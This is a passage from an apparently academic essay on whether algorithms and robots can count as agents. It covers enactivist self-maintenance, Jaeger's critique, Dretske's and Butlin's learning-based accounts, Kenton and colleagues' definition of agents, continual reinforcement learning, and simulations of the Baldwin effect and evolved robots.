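- Health never changed.

Under all three, choosing the better way of answering raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points, but it left the agent healthier at the next encounter only under the first. Over a further 40 encounters, mortal agents that used what they had learned about particular partners and kinds of request survived 1.3 encounters longer than agents that lumped all their experience together (1.0 in the second group).

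The finding about the next encounter follows from the design, because restoring every agent's health removes any difference in health. The effect of an agent's health on its choices is more informative. Chen and Chen measured how far the probabilities of the four actions shifted between robust and frail states, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was only 0.016 to 0.017 larger in mortal agents. Even this small gap isn't clearly due to mortality alone, since the other agents also pursued a different goal, an external score for getting protection efficiently.

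The experiment shows that a program can choose its words based on how they will affect its simulated body. Chen and Chen acknowledge that their agent doesn't produce itself and that its own organisation doesn't generate its norms. The agent therefore doesn't meet Barandiaran and colleagues' standard.

### Can an algorithm be an agent at all?

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that no purely algorithmic system will meet this standard, even inside a robot, and gives three reasons in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023).

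Organisms manufacture themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, the controlled conditions inside the cell let them take their working shapes, and the movement of substances through the membrane maintains those conditions. Each of these depends on the others. Staying alive is a goal that nobody gave the cell. An algorithm, by contrast, spends no energy on continuing to exist, and we can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance. Its goals come from people, even if training specifies them very indirectly.

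Another reason is that engineers separate software from hardware so that the same computer can run many different programs. In a cell, by contrast, the DNA codes for the enzymes that read it, so the "program" helps to build the machine that runs it. Jaeger argues that a robot body doesn't remove this separation, because someone else still has to provide the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software.

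His remaining reason is that algorithms work in a "small world" of variables and formats fixed in advance, whereas an organism lives in a "large world" where it first has to work out what is relevant. An algorithm could search for what is relevant only within a well-defined set of possibilities, but defining that set already requires knowing what is relevant. Jaeger draws on a 2022 paper he wrote with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman, which describes life as the point at which matter gives rise to mattering. He concludes that the obstacle is philosophical and that better technology of the present kind won't remove it.

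The argument from self-manufacture is the strongest, because cells manufacture themselves and ordinary programs don't. The argument about hardware is true of present computers, but Jaeger himself says that a system that generated its own hardware according to its own goals would overcome it. So this argument counts more against algorithms on present computers than against algorithms in general.

The argument from large worlds is less convincing. A bacterium doesn't work out that sugar is relevant, since evolution has given it receptors for sugar. If inherited receptors can solve the problem of identifying what is relevant for a bacterium, we need a reason why training couldn't solve it for a program. Jaeger also predicted that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would affect the world only through people. This has turned out to be wrong, as language models now send low-level commands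 directly to robots. But that doesn't refute his argument about self-manufacture, because a system can be very capable without having goals of its own.

Jaeger grants that a program can imitate self-production. Researchers have long been able to create self-producing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple local rules. But he argues, following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that a simulation of an organism must be incomplete. Even if that is right, and the simulation can't do everything an organism does, it could still maintain something or be a simpler kind of agent.

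### Agents that sacrifice themselves

A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and a person may run into a burning house to save a stranger's child. Neither act helps the bee or the person stay alive, yet the rescue is a clear case of agency.

Jaeger replies that most self-sacrifice in nature benefits offspring, relatives or other members of the species. He treats human suicide as a rare exception that takes great effort, because people have to overcome an innate drive to survive. Benefit to relatives may explain why bees evolved to sting, but it changes the norm from the bee's own survival to that of its relatives. Stapleton and Froese take seriously the possibility that the colony is the real agent, because social insects act for the whole to their own detriment. But this doesn't explain the case of the rescuer and the stranger's child.

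Defenders of the account could appeal to norms that don't come from metabolism, but the rescuer's last act would still fail the second part of the definition. Her habits and commitments also sustain one another, and she may be acting to remain the person they have made her. However, her death ends her commitments along with her metabolism, so the act maintains none of the processes that constitute her.

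A better reply distinguishes what makes something an agent from what each of its actions is for. The rescuer is an agent because she is a living thing that has kept itself going for years, and such a thing can adopt goals that conflict with its survival. This is plausible, but it makes the account less strict. If the rescuer can act fully as an agent on a norm that doesn't serve her continued existence, we need a further reason to deny agency to a machine that has only such norms.

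### Goals that somebody designed

An enactivist should judge a goal by whether reaching it helps to sustain the thing that pursues it, wherever the goal came from. A clean floor does nothing to sustain a robot vacuum cleaner. The usual complaint about a robot's goals is that an engineer put them there, but evolution gave bacteria their taste for sugar, and parents and teachers give children many of their goals. If a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would need food as much as any other bacterium, and it would be an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. Jaeger similarly expects any artificial general intelligence to come from a biological laboratory.

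Cleaning floors helps a robot last, because people repair cleaners that work well and throw out those that don't. But the owner does the maintaining, as a mother does when she warms her kitten, and the robot doesn't adjust its cleaning to its need for repair. A kitten that mews until its mother comes is different, because it acts to bring about the help it needs. Chen and Chen's agent resembles the mewing kitten, since it chooses its words to obtain protection and takes its own condition into account. It is less clear whether the agent really has anything to lose.

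### Can a simulated death supply a norm?

In Chen and Chen's simulation, a life ends when health reaches zero, and the agent can do nothing to restart it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* treats this kind of finality as relative to the agent, so the end still counts as final even if an outsider could restore some of the parts. This seems reasonable, since a patient can't restart their own stopped heart, though a doctor sometimes can.

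Being easy to store or copy doesn't show that a system has no stake in what happens while it is running. Programs can be copied, and Chen and Chen's experiment depended on this, because they saved each trained agent and continued it in several different ways. But clinics also freeze human embryos and thaw them years later, and a perfect copy of a bacterium would still need food.

A more serious objection is that the health number in Chen and Chen's simulation affects what the agent chooses but does nothing to sustain the process of choosing. When a bacterium's metabolism fails, the processes that steer it fail too. By contrast, the software that chooses the agent's actions runs just as well at a health of 1 as at 350, and it stops at 0 only because of a rule in the program. If the programmers deleted that rule, the agent would carry on at a health of 0.

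A designer could make the connection much closer. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* suggests simulations in which damage can also affect the agent's policy. An agent that neglected its body would then gradually lose the ability to look after it, and the processes that choose its actions would depend on the results of those actions. Jaeger would presumably still object that the computer running the simulation doesn't depend on the simulated body. Barandiaran and colleagues have weaker grounds to object, because they allow self-maintaining networks outside chemistry. If a simulated habit can sustain itself, as Egbert and Barandiaran hold, it is hard to see why a simulated body and its controller could not sustain each other.

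## Must an agent learn during its lifetime?

The bacterium that swims toward food meets the enactivists' definition of an agent, although it hardly learns at all. Some philosophers and AI researchers would exclude it because they hold that an agent must have learned its behavior. Most of them mean that the individual itself must have done the learning.

### Dretske's argument from meaning

When a man walks to the kitchen because he believes there is a drink there, nerve impulses make his muscles contract. Lockery and Stich describe the puzzle this raised for the philosopher Fred Dretske. If biology can explain every movement, there seems to be nothing left for the belief to explain. The belief is presumably a state of his brain, so it can cause movements, but its meaning might be irrelevant to what it causes. Dretske compares this to a soprano's high note, which may shatter a glass even though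 the meaning of the word she sings has nothing to do with it. *It Is What You Think* quotes his summary of the usual view among materialists, that the meaning of such states "won't help explain why they do what they do".

Dretske's answer, which he applied to agency in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), is that learning makes meaning relevant. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reconstructs the theory as three conditions. A piece of behaviour B is an action if an internal state R causes it and

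1. R correlates with some feature E of the surroundings;
2. the system has learned to produce B when it is in state R;
3. it learned to do so partly because R correlates with E.

In an old thermostat, the bend in a metal strip correlates with the room's temperature, and the strip switches on the heating when the room is cold. The correlation explains why the strip controls the switch, but only because an engineer knew about it and put the strip there. The thermostat meets condition 1 but not the other two.

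Dretske's plant is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Some state inside the plant must correlate with the season and trigger the change. The plant inherited this arrangement from ancestors that did well because of it. No engineer designed the arrangement, and the individual plant didn't learn it.

A bird that pecks at whatever it finds may discover that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view, and as the bird learns, that state comes to cause pecking. If the state had correlated with gravel, pecking would not have been rewarded and the connection would not have formed. So the bird now pecks when it is in that state partly because of what the state indicates. Nerve impulses trigger each movement of the beak, and the bird's history with pellets explains why those impulses go to the beak. For Dretske, the state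 now amounts to a thought that there is a red pellet ahead, and the peck is an action because the content of that thought helps to explain it.

Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or a designer could make it. Butlin considers the reply that thermostats and plants would then be agents, and finds it unsatisfying. Dretske's better reply was that natural selection explains why there are plants with this arrangement, whereas learning explains why this particular bird has its connection. That difference is real, but it may not matter much. This gilia has its arrangement because it descends from plants in which the same correlation held and was beneficial. That correlation is further in the past than the bird's, but it is still part of the explanation. Dretske's argument therefore shows one way meaning can explain behaviour, but not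 that it is the only way.

The plant example is also open to doubt, because Segundo Ortin and Calvo argue that plants learn, remember and anticipate. If they are right, some plants may meet Dretske's conditions. That would move the line between agents and other things but would not change his reason for drawing it.

### Learning which actions pay off later

Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt and adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to that answer. After training, one pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training connected the pattern to that output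 because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

What it lacks, according to Butlin, is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. The picture it receives next doesn't depend on how it labelled the last one. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation that follows, and a good learner has to take this into account. One common method keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken in the direction of the error

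R + γQ(next) − Q(now),

where R is the reward just received, Q(now) is the old estimate, Q(next) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 for placing a part in a box but nothing for picking up the suction wand it needs to do so. It has already learned to expect a reward of 1 once it is holding the wand. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the estimated value of picking up the wand is still 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The estimate rises, and the arm becomes more likely to pick up the wand, because holding it makes the later reward possible. Butlin holds that an agent must have learned in some such way, from information about how its outputs affect its later inputs. This account improves on Dretske's because it distinguishes AlexNet from the bird, but it does not answer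 Dennett's objection.

### Owning the mechanism

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, bases his argument on control rather than meaning. He argues that an agent has control only if the mechanism that produces its behaviour is its own, and that a mechanism becomes the agent's own through learning. His example is projective simulation, a learning program that turns perceptual input into output through a network of connections with adjustable probabilities.

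In the simplest test, the program defends a line against an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. The program can go left or right, and it blocks the attack if it goes the same way as the attacker. Each pairing of an arrow with a move starts with a weight of 1, and the program chooses between the two moves with probabilities proportional to their weights, so at first the arrows don't affect its choice and it blocks half the attacks. Each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the pairing that produced it. If the program never forgets, after eight successful responses to the arrow pointing right, that arrow's weights are 9 for moving right and 1 for moving left, so the program will move right with probability 9/10 when it sees that arrow.

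Räz denies that the early moves are actions, because they result from the designers' settings and a random number generator. The later probabilities are neither random nor set by the designers, so he counts the later moves as rudimentary actions. A program with the correct responses built in would block every attack from the start, but in his view its moves would belong to its designers.

After 250 rounds, the arrows reverse their meaning. The built-in program now fails every time. The success rate of one version of the learning program falls from over 90% to under 10%, which is worse than guessing, and then climbs back. But Räz describes another program that would also cope, by repeating whatever move last worked for a given arrow and switching after a failure. He denies that this program is an agent, because its designers have decided in advance how it will respond to every possible history.

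But the designers of the learning program have done something very similar. Its learning rule never changes, as Räz acknowledges, and the rule assigns a probability to each move after every possible history. The rule is more complicated and involves some chance, but it is hard to see why that should transfer ownership of the mechanism from the designers to the program. Someone who controlled all the program's experiences could also give it almost any probabilities, about as reliably as by typing them in. Räz is probably right that a learner depends less on what its designers knew, but this kind of independence comes in degrees and doesn't by itself make the mechanism the learner's own.

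### Acting differently if the world worked differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water well, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. This is an advantage over Orseau and colleagues' test, which uses only a system's actual behavior and so might wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

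Kenton and colleagues' example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It decides to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability p and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability

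pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Experimenters can then change either number and give the mouse enough trials to find out:

| Chance of going the intended way (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese when trying to go right | Chance of cheese when trying to go left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
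| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left in the second and third rows, which makes D a decision. The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants by handing out cheese wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

The definition doesn't specify when the adaptation has to happen. Suppose a robot mouse learned to go right in training and its weights are now fixed. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse will keep going right and succeed only 30% of the time, although engineers who retrained it would get a robot that goes left. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the trained policy, in general, is not. They treat thermostats in the same way. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler,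 the existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

The same reasoning should apply to evolution. In a population of mice that go right by instinct, moving the cheese to the left would not change any mouse's behaviour, but over many generations mice that went left would tend to replace them. If so, the adaptive system is the population under selection, and no single mouse needs to learn.

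Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This seems to explain why thermostats are useful, but it is an odd way to decide which things are agents, because the designers were already agents and would have made almost any tool differently if they had known it would work differently. The definition also gives little support to a requirement of lifetime learning, since adaptation can happen before an individual exists or without lasting change. A route planner that receives a new map will choose a new route and may keep no trace of the old one. Butlin denies that such planners are agents because they don't learn, but they seem to be good candidates under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

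### What counts as a change?

Every argument so far depends on our being able to distinguish a system that changes its behaviour from one that only responds. In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. Abel and colleagues quote him to support their claim that adaptivity depends on a frame of reference.

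*Adaptive Control Theory*, an early encyclopaedia article, describes a simple servo that is adaptive under one definition of "policy" but not under another. The servo sets a motor's voltage according to the error, which is how far the motor is from its target. If a policy is a rule that links error to voltage, the servo has one policy and never changes it. If a policy is a fixed voltage, the servo selects a new one whenever the error changes, and is therefore adaptive.

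Even with this choice, a servo and a person still differ. If an experimenter reverses the sign of the servo's input, the servo pushes in the wrong direction and begins to oscillate. After the same kind of reversal, a person tracking a moving target reverses their response in less than half a second. According to the article, researchers can use well-defined procedures to measure how adaptive a controller is once they have agreed on which changes they are looking for.

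Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make the choice explicit. They call any function from histories of actions and observations to probabilities of actions an agent. To say whether an agent λ learns, one first picks a set of simpler agents, called a basis. A learning rule σ selects a member of the basis after each history h, and the basis generates λ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour:

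λ(h) = σ(h)(h).

The expression on the right means that σ picks a base agent after history h, which then responds to h. The agent λ reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single base agent for ever, meaning it can stop learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes this as permanently adopting one of the fixed base behaviours. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates but that never reaches the basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

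Whether a thermostat counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. If the basis contains only "always on" and "always off", a thermostat in a changeable climate switches between them forever, so it is a continual learner. If we add "on below 20 degrees, otherwise off" to the basis, the same thermostat matches one member from the start and never learns. The 2023 paper proves that, for any agent, infinitely many bases generate it without containing it. It also notes that any agent reaches a basis that contains it.

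Abel, Precup and their co-authors argue that this doesn't make the definition empty, because practical constraints usually suggest a basis. For a robot with a neural network, the natural basis is the set of policies the network could have with different weights. Switching between them means changing the weights, which is close to what most people mean by learning. But they define when learning is worth continuing and don't make it a condition of agency, since they count a fixed policy as an agent. Their definition also concerns endless futures, so nobody can observe whether a dog that dies at twelve would have met it by learning forever.

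### Four hard cases

Some animals and people test the learning requirement more directly than thermostats do. The table shows what Dretske's conditions and Kenton and colleagues' definition seem to imply about them:

| Case | Dretske | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Newly hatched turtle | not yet an agent | perhaps only together with evolution |
| Adult who can't form lasting memories | agent | agent |
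| Expert whose skill can no longer change | agent | the skill alone is not |
| Exact duplicate of an adult, with no past | not yet an agent | agent |

A sea turtle hatches on a beach at night, crawls around driftwood and heads for the water, having had no chance to learn how. Räz would have to deny that it acts, as he holds that even humans are not agents at birth. This seems wrong, since the turtle steers toward something it needs and corrects its course. Kenton and colleagues' definition does bring out a limitation, because hatchlings head for the brightest horizon and will crawl inland toward the lights of a hotel. Evolution fitted the turtle to beaches without hotels, and the turtle can't correct the mismatch by itself. But a creature can pursue a goal by a means that sometimes fails. When Butlin introduces his account, he allows that the history behind an agent's goals may be one of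 "learning or selection", so the turtle could qualify.

Henry Molaison lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could still learn some skills, and improved from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Suppose someone couldn't learn even skills like that. If we told her the front door was locked, she could still go round to the back, though she would soon forget why. She is clearly an agent, so agency can't require the ability to learn now. Dretske can agree, because her earlier learning still explains what she does.

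Accounts disagree more about the expert. A typist whose skill had become fixed would type nonsense if someone rearranged the keys, and would keep doing so. A robot with frozen weights is in much the same position. Butlin rejects the view that freezing a trained system ends its agency, because the system's outputs still result from the right kind of learning. That position seems more plausible than the conclusion in *Discovering Agents*, at least for a skill that works well. An agent doesn't stop pursuing a goal just because it can no longer learn another way to reach it. A real typist would notice the nonsense and look at the keys, so the person would pass the test even if the skill alone would not.

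Philosophers call the duplicate "swampman" and imagine that chance events in a swamp produce an exact copy of a living adult. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that he is a problem for theories that base the meaning of mental states on a history of selection or learning, because he has no such history. He would walk, talk and look for his keys exactly as the original would, yet Dretske's conditions imply that none of this is action. Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent. This position is consistent, but it means that nobody could tell whether swampman is an agent by examining what he is like or how he would respond.

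Copied robots raise a similar problem in a more realistic case. If a factory loads one robot's trained network into a second robot, the second has learned nothing in its own life. Someone who insists on individual learning would have to say that the original acts and the copy doesn't, although they behave identically. A defender of Dretske could reply that the copy inherits the original's history, since its connections exist because of what the original learned. But if a file can pass on the benefits of learning, it is hard to see why genes couldn't pass on the benefits of selection. The turtle would then be an agent too, and agency would no longer require lifetime learning.

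### Learning as evidence and as an advantage

These cases suggest that an agent need not learn, but learning can still be good evidence of agency. A fixed series of movements may suit its surroundings by luck. Luck is a poor explanation if a system repeatedly changes its behaviour when the old behaviour stops working, across many different changes in its surroundings. This evidence isn't conclusive, since AlexNet improves with experience but doesn't seem to pursue anything, and even a shoe adapts to the shape of a foot. Failure to learn is even weaker evidence against agency, because a system may already do well in every situation it meets.

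The case for learning as a source of competence is much stronger. The 2023 paper on continual reinforcement learning compares two learners in a grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. The version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing at every step, and the learners aren't told when it does. One learner always moves its estimates by a tenth of the latest error, while the other makes smaller and smaller adjustments until it stops learning. Over 250 runs, the learner that never stopped received more reward on average.

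Even in a world that stays the same, learning can spare designers from anticipating everything. Räz describes a maze of 6 by 9 squares in which projective simulation receives a reward only at the goal. It needs several hundred steps to get there at first and about 15 after training, while the shortest route takes 14. A designer could store that route in advance, but if any of the 54 squares might contain a wall, there are 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible layouts, which is too many to store a route for each.

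However, staying ready to learn makes an agent perform worse while its environment stays the same. In the game with the arrows, a program that never forgets approaches perfect blocking as long as the arrows keep their meaning. One that forgets quickly never does as well, but it recovers sooner after a reversal. The basic program needs about 100 rounds to reach its best performance, so learning would help it little if the arrows changed their meaning every ten rounds.

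## What happens when creatures both evolve and learn?

An agent may not need to learn, but most animals do, and they inherit the ability. From the late 1980s, researchers studied how evolution and learning interact by simulating creatures that did both. Many of these creatures had a neural network in a simple body, and the experiments helped make that combination a standard subject of research.

### Baldwin's idea

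In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that what animals learn can influence how their species evolves, even though they don't pass on what they have learned. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney gives the example of a short-necked animal that stretches to reach the leaves of a tall tree. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that this stretching would cause its young to be born with slightly longer necks. That would require a way of writing the effects of stretching back into the genes.

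Baldwin's explanation doesn't require this. Animals that are good at stretching survive and have young that are also good at stretching. If a mutation later produces a longer neck, the animals that have it reach the leaves with less effort, so the mutation spreads. Mayley (1996) quotes Baldwin's claim that in this way "adaptations become congenital".

The Baldwin effect has two halves. First, learning keeps creatures alive when their genes provide only part of a useful behaviour. Then, because learning has disadvantages, genes that make the behaviour inborn tend to replace the learning. Turney complains that computer scientists have concentrated on the first half.

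### A needle in a haystack

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) presented what they believed was the first simulation to show how large the effect could be. In their deliberately extreme case, a creature's neural network has 20 possible connections and helps it reproduce only if exactly the right ones are present. A creature with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so without learning, evolution can only try the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks at random.

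Each creature has 20 genes, one for each connection. A gene can fix the connection as present, fix it as absent or leave it as a switch for the creature to set. On each learning trial, the creature sets all its switches at random. It keeps the settings if they produce the good network and otherwise tries again. Belew (1990), who replicated the experiment in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, reports that there were 1,000 creatures, each with 1,000 trials, and that at the start half of all genes were switches, a quarter were fixed correctly and a quarter were fixed wrongly.

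A creature with even one wrong fixed gene can never succeed. The chance of having none is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three of the first 1,000 creatures have any hope. On average, these three have about 13 switches. Thirteen switches have 8,192 possible settings, and 1,000 random trials find the right one about 11% of the time. Some creatures have fewer switches and better odds, but overall we should expect only about one success for every two starting populations. (Belew estimates about two successes per population, but he assumes that each creature has ten switches.)

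Creatures that succeed sooner have more offspring. In Belew's version, the fitness of a creature that needs g trials is

1 + 19(1,000 − g)/1,000.

A creature born with the good network therefore has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. For creatures with no wrong genes, the formula gives these averages:

| Switches left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
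|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | no trials needed | 20 |

Without learning, only the last row would have a fitness above 1. With learning, each correct gene that replaces a switch raises fitness, so selection can build up the correct genes step by step. In a commentary on the model, Houghton says this gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

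Hinton and Nowlan's learning populations needed far fewer than a million creatures to find the good network, while populations that didn't learn never found it. Learning also made the solution easier to keep. When a creature with the right genes mates with one that has different genes, their young usually have some of the genes wrong. So without learning, a good set of genes had, on average, fewer than one good descendant in the next generation. Learning raised that average above one.

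The second half of Baldwin's story, in which inherited settings replace learned ones, remained incomplete. The last few switches tended to persist because fixing them brought little benefit. A creature with five switches needs only about 30 trials to find the right settings, so fixing them all correctly raises its fitness by just 3%.

*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* objects that Hinton and Nowlan's model used random search instead of real learning. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since Hinton and Nowlan point out that a better learning method would strengthen the effect in problems where partial success gives some guidance. A more important assumption is that a creature recognises the good network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan accept that creatures must have this ability before the Baldwin effect can begin, so their creatures inherit a standard of success as well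 as a capacity to learn.

The model also assumes one gene for each connection. In animals, genes shape the brain through a long process of development, and Downing's *Development and the Baldwin Effect* adds such a process to the model. Development matters because the slope depends on similar genes producing similar creatures. If a small genetic change could rewire half the brain, a creature's success in learning the right behaviour would be little evidence that its genes were close to producing that behaviour directly.

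As Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge, the main limitation is that evolution doesn't need learning to create a gentle slope if it already has one to climb. Nobody knows how often natural evolution faces problems without such a slope, but engineers sometimes face them. In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) found that evolutionary programs with a local search, which plays the part of learning, consistently outperformed programs without one. They also proved that, on one family of test problems, the running time of Baldwinian search doesn't depend on a parameter k, while the running times of plain evolution and Lamarckian search rise steeply with it. So copying what an individual has learned into its genes, as Lamarckian search does, isn't always faster, even when a programmer can do it.

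### Ackley and Littman's world

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman reported a simulation that, unlike Hinton and Nowlan's, gave creatures a world to sense and move around in. They lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, carnivores to avoid and walls they could bump into. Creatures died if they ran out of energy or health, and reproduced if they had enough energy.

Each creature had two neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a move. The evaluation network turned the same information into a single number, the creature's own estimate of how well things were going. A learning rule made the creature more likely to repeat a move in similar circumstances if the number rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell. A creature inherited the starting weights of both networks. The evaluation network's weights stayed fixed throughout the creature's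 life, while the action network's weights changed as it learned. The creature passed on only the weights it had been born with.

Suppose one creature's evaluation network gives a higher number near plants, and another's gives a higher number near walls. Both creatures learn successfully by their own standards, but the first learns to approach plants, which are its food, while the second learns to approach walls and probably starves. No programmer had to tell the creatures that plants were good, because those whose inherited standards led them away from plants left few descendants. Their goals therefore depend less on a designer than the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning experiment does, although programmers still wrote the learning rule and decided what would kill a creature.

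Ackley and Littman compared creatures that both evolved and learned with creatures that only learned, only evolved, had fixed random networks or moved at random. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, and those that only learned did better than those that only evolved. But Ackley and Littman published no code, learning rates or statistical tests.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. They also tried creatures that replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out, or before the run ended:

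| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Neural populations that only evolved did worst of all, behind those with fixed random networks, which lasted 905 steps, and those that moved at random, which lasted 864. This suggests that learning can help a population before evolution has had time to have much effect. It is weak evidence against evolution in general, because 2,000 steps allow few generations.

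The results for the rule-based creatures matter more for the view of agents as neural networks. Creatures whose neural networks learned survived about 61 steps longer when they also evolved. Among creatures that both evolved and learned, those that used rules survived about 202 steps longer than those that used neural networks. Even rule-based creatures that only learned outlived neural-network creatures that did both. Learning in this world therefore did not require a simple neural network, and rules worked better. The networks had only a single layer, though, so larger ones might have done better.

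Ackley and Littman observed the second half of the Baldwin effect only in a run of more than three million steps. At first, creatures were born with evaluation networks that favoured plants but had to learn to approach them. Learning kept the creatures alive until, over many generations, approaching plants became an inborn tendency of the action network and no longer had to be learned.

Instinct could also protect bad standards from selection, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding. For example, if creatures are born avoiding carnivores, an evaluation network that wrongly treats carnivores as good may do little harm, so selection doesn't remove it. For a while, a creature can then behave well even though its inherited standard would teach it to behave badly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify an agent's goals from the standard by which it learns. Both findings come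 from very long runs of the original simulation, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave it to future work to test whether they also occur with rules.

### Robots that inherit ways of learning

Ackley and Littman's creatures inherited a standard for learning, but they all used the same learning rule. In robotics, Stefano Nolfi, Domenico Parisi, Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai studied controllers in which more of the learning process could evolve. Nolfi and Floreano's 1999 review, *Learning and evolution*, explains why this might help. A robot's sensors supply a lot of information, but only very indirect evidence of how well the robot is doing or how it should change. Evolution might find ways to turn the sensor readings into a teaching signal.

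Nolfi and Parisi tested the combination of evolution and learning with a small wheeled robot that had to find a target it couldn't sense from a distance. The walls of its arena alternated between dark and bright from one generation to the next, which changed how far away its infrared sensors could detect them, so no fixed response to the sensors was ideal for both. One part of the robot's network drove the wheels, while another used the same sensor readings to produce motor outputs that the first part learned from as if they were correct. Selection acted on the starting weights of both parts. Robots that evolved and learned in this way did better than robots that only evolved.

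Floreano and his colleagues removed the inherited weights altogether. In their robots, the genes specified how connections should change and how fast, but every robot began life with small random weights. One of the available rules was a version of Hebb's, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together:

Δw = η(1 − w)xy

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, x and y are the activities of the two neurons, and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.5 and both neurons are fully active, a weight of 0.2 rises to 0.6 on the first step and to 0.8 on the next. Other rules could also weaken connections, for instance when only one of the neurons was active.

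In one of Urzelai and Floreano's tasks, a robot had to switch on a lamp by driving to a black patch, and it scored only for time spent under the lit lamp. Populations that inherited rules for changing their weights solved this in fewer generations than populations that inherited fixed weights. They also coped better when the researchers changed the colour of the walls, rearranged the arena, or moved the controller from simulation into a real robot or from a small robot to a larger one.

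This is good evidence that lifetime change can make a controller less dependent on a particular body. A robot with fixed weights had inherited connections that suited one set of sensors and wheels, while a robot with inherited rules could set its connections anew in each body. It is less clear how much of this was learning in the usual sense. In earlier robots of this kind, which Floreano built with Francesco Mondada, the weights kept changing even after the robot's behaviour had become stable. Changes in weights seem to have been partly how these robots controlled themselves from moment to moment, and not only a record of what they had learned. (The converse case also exists, since some evolved networks learn with fixed weights.)

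### Bodies that make learning faster

The robots' bodies stayed the same while their controllers evolved. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Gupta, Savarese and colleagues instead evolved the bodies of simulated creatures. Each creature inherited only its body and had to learn to control it from scratch.

Each body consisted of a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs with motorised joints. Mutations could add or remove limbs, change their size or density, or alter the joints, allowing about 10¹⁸ different bodies. The creatures lived on flat ground, on varied ground with hills, steps and rubble, or on varied ground where they also had to push a box to a target.

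Each run started with 576 different bodies. Each body received a neural network with random weights and learned by reinforcement from 5 million interactions with its surroundings. Its fitness was the average reward it earned at the end of training. The program then repeatedly drew four creatures at random, copied the body of the fittest with a mutation, and gave the copy a new random network to train. The copy replaced the oldest creature in the population. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

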